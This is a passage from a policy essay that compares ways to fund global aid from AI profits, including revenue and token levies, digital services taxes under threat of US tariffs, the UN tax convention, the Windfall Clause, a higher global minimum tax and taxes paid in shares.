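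A percentage levy stays a fixed share of the price, but its revenue still falls if prices drop faster than use grows. It would also tax speakers of some languages more for the same work, because the same sentence takes more tokens in their languages. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for different languages to correct this.

### Mistral's levy on revenue

A levy on revenue does not require counting tokens. Mensch proposes one for every company that sells AI models commercially in Europe, including foreign companies and Mistral. One report put the rate at 1–5%, which Mistral has not confirmed. At that rate, a company with €1 billion of European sales would pay €10–50 million a year, compared with €100,000–500,000 at the UN's rates.

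The proceeds would go to a central fund for new content and the cultural sector in Europe, so this is not a solidarity levy. In return, AI companies would get protection from liability for training on material openly available online. Tech.eu quotes Mensch as saying that developers "urgently need" legal certainty. The companies would partly be paying for this protection, which may explain why an AI company is proposing the levy. A levy for health or climate aid would give them no comparable benefit.

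### Which country can tax a foreign AI company

Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. An AI company can also serve users in a country without having an office there.

Countries usually get around this rule with digital services taxes (DSTs), which are national taxes on the revenue, rather than the profit, that large digital firms earn from users in that country. Kenya introduced a 1.5% DST in 2021. It raised $5 million in 2024, which implies taxed revenue of about $330 million. Kenya then replaced it with a tax at an effective rate of 3%. According to Human Rights Watch, the old and new taxes together raised $12 million in the latest fiscal year. Kenya has no tax treaty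 with the United States, so the physical-presence rule can't be the main reason these sums are small. A country acting alone also struggles to make foreign companies report and pay.

The customer's country is a better place to charge the tax than the provider's. Wossnig's simulation models an economy in which AI does much of the work and foreign companies own the AI. Licence fees equal to about 13% of national output leave the country each year, and ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing from them because they are deductible. A 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country collects 3.7% of output, and moving the servers abroad barely changes this. The 13% is an assumption about how much AI companies can charge, so the ranking of the taxes is more informative than the amounts.

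Wossnig reaches the opposite conclusion for a country where the AI companies are based. A token tax on American providers would miss any use served from outside the United States, much as Sweden's tax on its own brokers missed the share trades that moved to London. A levy on local customers is harder to avoid, but it needs rules against companies that try to book their income in low-tax countries.

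### American retaliation

The countries with the best case for a levy on AI revenue therefore have to collect it largely from American companies, and the US government has been hostile to such taxes. On 26 June 2026 President Trump said that any country with a digital services tax (DST) would immediately face a 100% tariff on its exports to the United States (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*, 2026). Swanson and Smialek reported that the tariff would override existing trade deals (*Trump Threatens to Impose 100% Tariff on European Countries Over Tech Taxes*, 2026). The EU had just finalised such a deal, and it refused to back down (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026).

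Trump doesn't appear to have carried out the threat, and "immediately" may have been an exaggeration. In February the Supreme Court had struck down tariffs he imposed under an emergency law. The main alternative, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices but requires an investigation first. But the United States has already investigated the DSTs of France, Austria, Spain and Italy, which could shorten the process.

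The administration has kept using Section 301. In July, Trump announced an investigation under that law into the EU's fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). In November, the US trade office, USTR (2026), ruled against 14 economies under the same law. Those 14 cases concerned manufacturing, but they make a tariff in response to digital taxes more plausible.

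The ticket levy applied to passengers on every airline, while a levy on AI revenue would fall mostly on a few American companies. Exempting small AI companies, as Irwin and colleagues propose, would protect local start-ups but would also make the levy look more like a tax aimed at American companies.

### The UN tax convention

UN members are negotiating a framework convention on tax that could at least change the physical-presence rule, with a separate protocol on cross-border services, including digital ones. African countries want the right to tax companies where customers pay and where companies engage with a market, which could cover digital subscriptions. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, reports that the sixth of nine negotiating sessions opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. Three more are due in 2027, and the text should reach the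 General Assembly that September.

The United States has walked out of the talks and says it will oppose the outcome. Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the UK joined it in voting against the terms of reference. South Korea was an early member of the ticket levy group, and the UK called for new solidarity levies at COP31, so support for small levies doesn't guarantee support for new taxing rights.

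The convention would bind only the countries that ratify it. It could give Kenya and its neighbours common rules and better information about what companies sell there, which might help with enforcement. It couldn't stop the United States from imposing tariffs.

### Could a coalition withstand the pressure?

Irwin and colleagues propose a coalition of willing countries in response to the threat of an American veto. A company can ignore Kenya more easily than the EU, and American tariffs on many trading partners at once would hurt American importers. The paper cites the EU's data protection law and AI Act, which the EU adopted despite American opposition.

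Those precedents are weaker than they look because the EU passed both laws by majority vote, while a tax would need unanimity, which the FTT never won. A coalition could avoid that problem with separate national taxes, like the ticket levy, but each state would then face its own tariff. A 100% tariff on $12 million of Kenya's exports would cost as much as the country's digital taxes raise in a year.

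Trump's threatened tariff is 100% whatever the levy's rate, so a low rate would raise less money for the same risk. If the members of a coalition bought $50 billion of American AI services a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $25 million, and one of 3% would raise $1.5 billion. Few governments would risk their exports for $25 million, so the small size that made the ticket levy acceptable is a disadvantage here. The EU's refusal to back down suggests that a large bloc can defend taxes its members already have. Introducing a new one is harder, and the draft plan for the next EU budget that Butler described in June left out a digital tax.

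Value-added tax (VAT) may be a safer option, since it applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike and about 170 countries already have one. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, told Bloomberg Government that countries should extend VAT to digital services it doesn't yet cover instead of inventing an AI tax. A government could then set aside part of the VAT on AI subscriptions for aid. But that money would come out of its own budget, when governments already fear that AI will reduce their revenue from wage taxes. In the worst case modelled by the Windfall Trust, a non-profit, tax revenue in developed countries falls by 15%. Most American proposals for taxing AI would accordingly use the money for workers at home.

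## Sharing AI windfall profits

Windfall sharing takes part of an AI company's profits, and only once they are extremely large, whereas a levy on sales or electricity applies whether or not the company makes a profit. The best-known version is a promise by companies rather than a law, so no government has to risk American tariffs.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms sign a binding contract, well before they earn any windfall profits, to give part of them away. It defines a windfall as annual profit above about 1% of world output, which no company has yet earned. The money would go to a separate body, the distributor, which would spend it for people around the world and could sue the firm if it didn't pay. OpenAI was among the funders of the work.

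Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm whose profit equals 10% of world output would give nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% (0.009% of world output), and 20% of profit above 1% (1.8% of world output). The total is 1.809% of world output, or about 18% of the firm's profit.

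*Predistribution over Redistribution*, a critique by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, mistakenly says such a firm would give away only about 1.81% of its profits. That figure is the donation's share of world output, and the donation would be about 18.1% of the firm's profits, ten times what the critique says. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, it would be about $2.2 trillion a year, or some $265 for every person alive.

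At today's prices, the lowest threshold is a profit of about $120 billion a year. In 2020, Saudi Aramco was the only company above it. Technology profits have grown a lot since then, so some technology companies may now exceed the threshold too, but they would owe little. A company with a profit of $160 billion would give 1% of the $40 billion above the threshold, or $400 million.

The companies best known for AI are far below the threshold and would owe nothing under the clause. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. The 3% revenue levy that Amodei has suggested would raise about $300 million from OpenAI and $510 million from Anthropic in the same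 quarter, if it applied to all their revenue. At that rate, the two companies alone would cover the UN's $3 billion target within a year. But the levy would add to OpenAI's losses unless the company raised prices.

### Why a firm might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues think that signing a windfall clause would earn a firm its customers' goodwill, help it recruit researchers and make governments less likely to tax it heavily or seize its assets. The main attraction is that the promise costs little while a windfall looks unlikely.

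O'Keefe and colleagues give an example in 2010 dollars. A firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion every year from then on. After discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost today at $649 million. They compare this with the $414 million given away in 2015 by Gilead, a drug company and that year's largest corporate donor. The comparison makes the promise look more expensive than it is, since $649 million is the cost of the whole promise and Gilead gave its money in a single year.

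Under the same calculation, the expected cost of the promise rises to about $340 billion if the firm has a 20% chance of a windfall starting in ten years. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that firms will be less willing to sign once a windfall is in sight, and call the project time-sensitive. None of the leading AI companies appears to have signed in the six years since.

Waiting also weakens the legal case for signing. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest and courts expect charitable gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, the courts use the tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income, which a firm giving away 18% of its profit would exceed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signed, just as it would judge share options.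 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that later brought him over $5.3 billion, but they were worth far less when the board approved them. This defence works only if the windfall was unlikely when the firm signed.

OpenAI once had its own windfall rule, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The Windfall Clause should be harder to drop because the distributor would be a party to the contract and would have to agree to the change.

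### Whether the promise would hold

A firm could try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits. A firm could also sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit under the clause. These answers seem sound, though they don't cover researchers who leave to found a company that hasn't signed before their work is worth anything.

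Investors are a harder problem because they may prefer firms that haven't promised to give profits away. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting firms give the distributor shares instead of cash, so that a firm could then raise money by selling new shares with a prior claim on the profits. They concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid putting signatories at a disadvantage.

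The Collective Intelligence Project objects that the clause takes effect only after one company has become enormously rich, and that such a company could get the contract overturned or ignore it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest protections such as choosing courts with wide reach and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. They admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

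The critique also argues that governments would probably break up or nationalise such a company before it owed much. The US government broke up the Bell System, a telephone monopoly whose revenue at its peak was about 0.4% of world output. The two objections are in tension, because if a government can break up a company, a court can probably hold it to a contract. But nationalisation would be bad for people abroad, because the government that took the profits would have little reason to share them.

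The Collective Intelligence Project would rather share the gains from AI earlier, for example by pooling computing power across countries and paying for digital infrastructure where people lack it. The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI has similar aims, and it needs money now, which the windfall clause can't supply.

### A global tax on the largest profits

A tax would also apply to firms that refuse to sign a profit-sharing agreement. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building such a tax on the 15% global minimum tax, which countries negotiated through the OECD. The minimum tax applies to corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

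Suppose such a group books $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. That is 10 percentage points below the 15% minimum, a shortfall of $1 billion. That country can collect the shortfall first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the headquarters country can. If neither does, a backstop rule lets other countries where the group operates collect it.

The Windfall Trust proposes gradually raising the minimum tax rate for the most profitable multinationals to perhaps 25%, above the OECD average of 20.2%. Smaller firms would keep paying national rates, which would make the system progressive. The Trust roughly estimates that a 25% minimum would bring in at least $400 billion more a year.

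The minimum tax does little for a country where a company has many users but books no profit. A second part of the OECD deal, called Pillar One, would help such countries, but it has stalled, mainly because of American objections. It would let the countries where a company's customers are located tax a quarter of its profit above 10% of revenue. A company with $100 billion of revenue and $40 billion of profit has $30 billion above that threshold, so those countries could tax $7.5 billion between them. A country with 10% of the company's sales could tax $750 million, which would yield $150 million at a rate of 20%. The Windfall Trust suggests raising the share from a quarter to as much as half, which could double these amounts.

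#### The American exemption

The United States withdrew its support for the deal in January 2025. That June, the G7 agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from much of the minimum tax, and the countries in the OECD talks accepted this on 5 January 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). For financial years starting in 2026 or later, these groups are exempt from the headquarters rule and the backstop rule but still subject to domestic top-up taxes, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). The United States was the only country with this exemption when the January 2026 agreement was announced, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

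Ireland, for example, can still top up the tax on profits that an American AI company books there. If the company books them in a tax haven that charges no top-up, other countries can't charge it instead. Raising the minimum rate wouldn't close this gap, so the $400 billion estimate looks too optimistic while the exemption lasts.

The Windfall Trust accepts that its plan is unrealistic for now. It is counting on a change of government in Washington, or on an economic crisis that makes radical ideas acceptable, as the pandemic did with direct payments to citizens. Even then, a profit tax would raise nothing from a company losing money, and past losses usually reduce a company's tax for some years after it becomes profitable.

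### Payment in shares

A government can collect a tax paid in shares before a firm makes a profit. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-off American tax that AI firms would pay by issuing new shares to the public. At a rate of 10%, a firm with 90 million shares would issue 10 million more. Each existing owner's stake would shrink by a tenth, and the public would gain if the firm later became very valuable.

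Bearer-Friend and Polcz leave the rate to politicians but don't want the public to have a controlling stake. A public fund could hold the shares and vote on company decisions, or the government could give them to individuals, who would have little influence. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect owners to sue, claiming that the tax takes their property without compensation. They reply that the tax dilutes the value of existing shares without confiscating any.

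Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger version, a bill that would take a 50% stake in AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warns that the bill could face a constitutional challenge.

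Sanders estimates that the fund would initially pay about $1,000 per person a year, or $340 billion for some 340 million Americans. The bill allows yearly spending of 5% of the value of the fund's shares, so the shares would have to be worth at least $6.8 trillion. The fund couldn't sell them and would depend on dividends. Since it would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $680 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable, so payments on that scale look a long way off.

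Other countries would struggle to copy this. Kenya can tax what an American company sells in Kenya, but it has no practical way to make the company issue shares.

### Who has a claim to the profits

Headquarters countries can argue that their universities, infrastructure and public research made the companies possible. They also benefit most from the current tax rules. Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, according to the Windfall Trust, but earns less than half of its revenue there.

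Countries where the AI is used reply that the profits come from their customers. Pillar One is based on this principle, which favours countries that spend a lot. In the example above, a poor country with 0.1% of the company's sales could tax $7.5 million of profit, raising $1.5 million.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that all of humanity bears the risks of AI, and that automation could stop poor countries from industrialising through cheap labour, as others have done. An extra dollar also does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. These reasons for giving everyone a share apply regardless of what people buy.

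Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that AI companies trained their models on writing, faces and voices taken from "the broader commons of our shared humanity". That argument applies to Kenyans as much as Americans, but their tax would compensate only the American public. They made the case again in August 2026 in a magazine article, *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026).

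The universal claim seems the best founded of the three but also the hardest to collect on. The United States can tax the companies or take their shares, while people in poor countries would depend on American generosity or on a promise like the Windfall Clause.

### Who would control the money

Under a global minimum tax, each government would keep what it collected, and nothing would oblige it to spend the money abroad. Even a government that reserved some of the money for aid could later reverse that decision, as France did with its ticket levy.

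The Windfall Clause would avoid this by paying a distributor that isn't part of any government. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the distributor could do more good per dollar, because governments favour their own citizens. An obvious objection is that nobody would have elected it. They suggest letting the public elect some of its decision-makers, giving international organisations a say, and allowing individuals to challenge its decisions in court. They also suggest giving the firms some influence over the spending so that they will sign, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of limiting the firms' power.

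The proposals for sharing AI windfall profits leave open how to divide the money. Equal shares for every state would give Tuvalu as much as India. Equal shares per person would avoid that but would send money to rich people too.

A historical precedent from the Belgian Congo shows why the choice of recipient matters. In 1946 a company that had made huge profits from uranium there feared nationalisation and offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare in the colony. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese had no say in the decision.

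The clause would also leave control of the AI itself with the company, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. Public shareholding would give some control to the country's own public, but not to foreigners. Under Sanders's bill, the American president would appoint the fund's seven board members and the Senate would confirm them.

### What AI companies offer people abroad

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents policy ideas to ensure that advanced AI "benefits everyone". One is a public wealth fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, as Roll Call reports. Citizens of a country without large AI companies would need their own government to buy them a stake. Amodei suggested in June that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. The revenue from these taxes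 would also stay in the country that collected it, unless governments agreed to share it.

OpenAI also has a programme for other governments, called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) says it will help them build data centres and provide a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, in coordination with the US government. This could give more people access to AI, but it wouldn't give them a share of OpenAI's profits.
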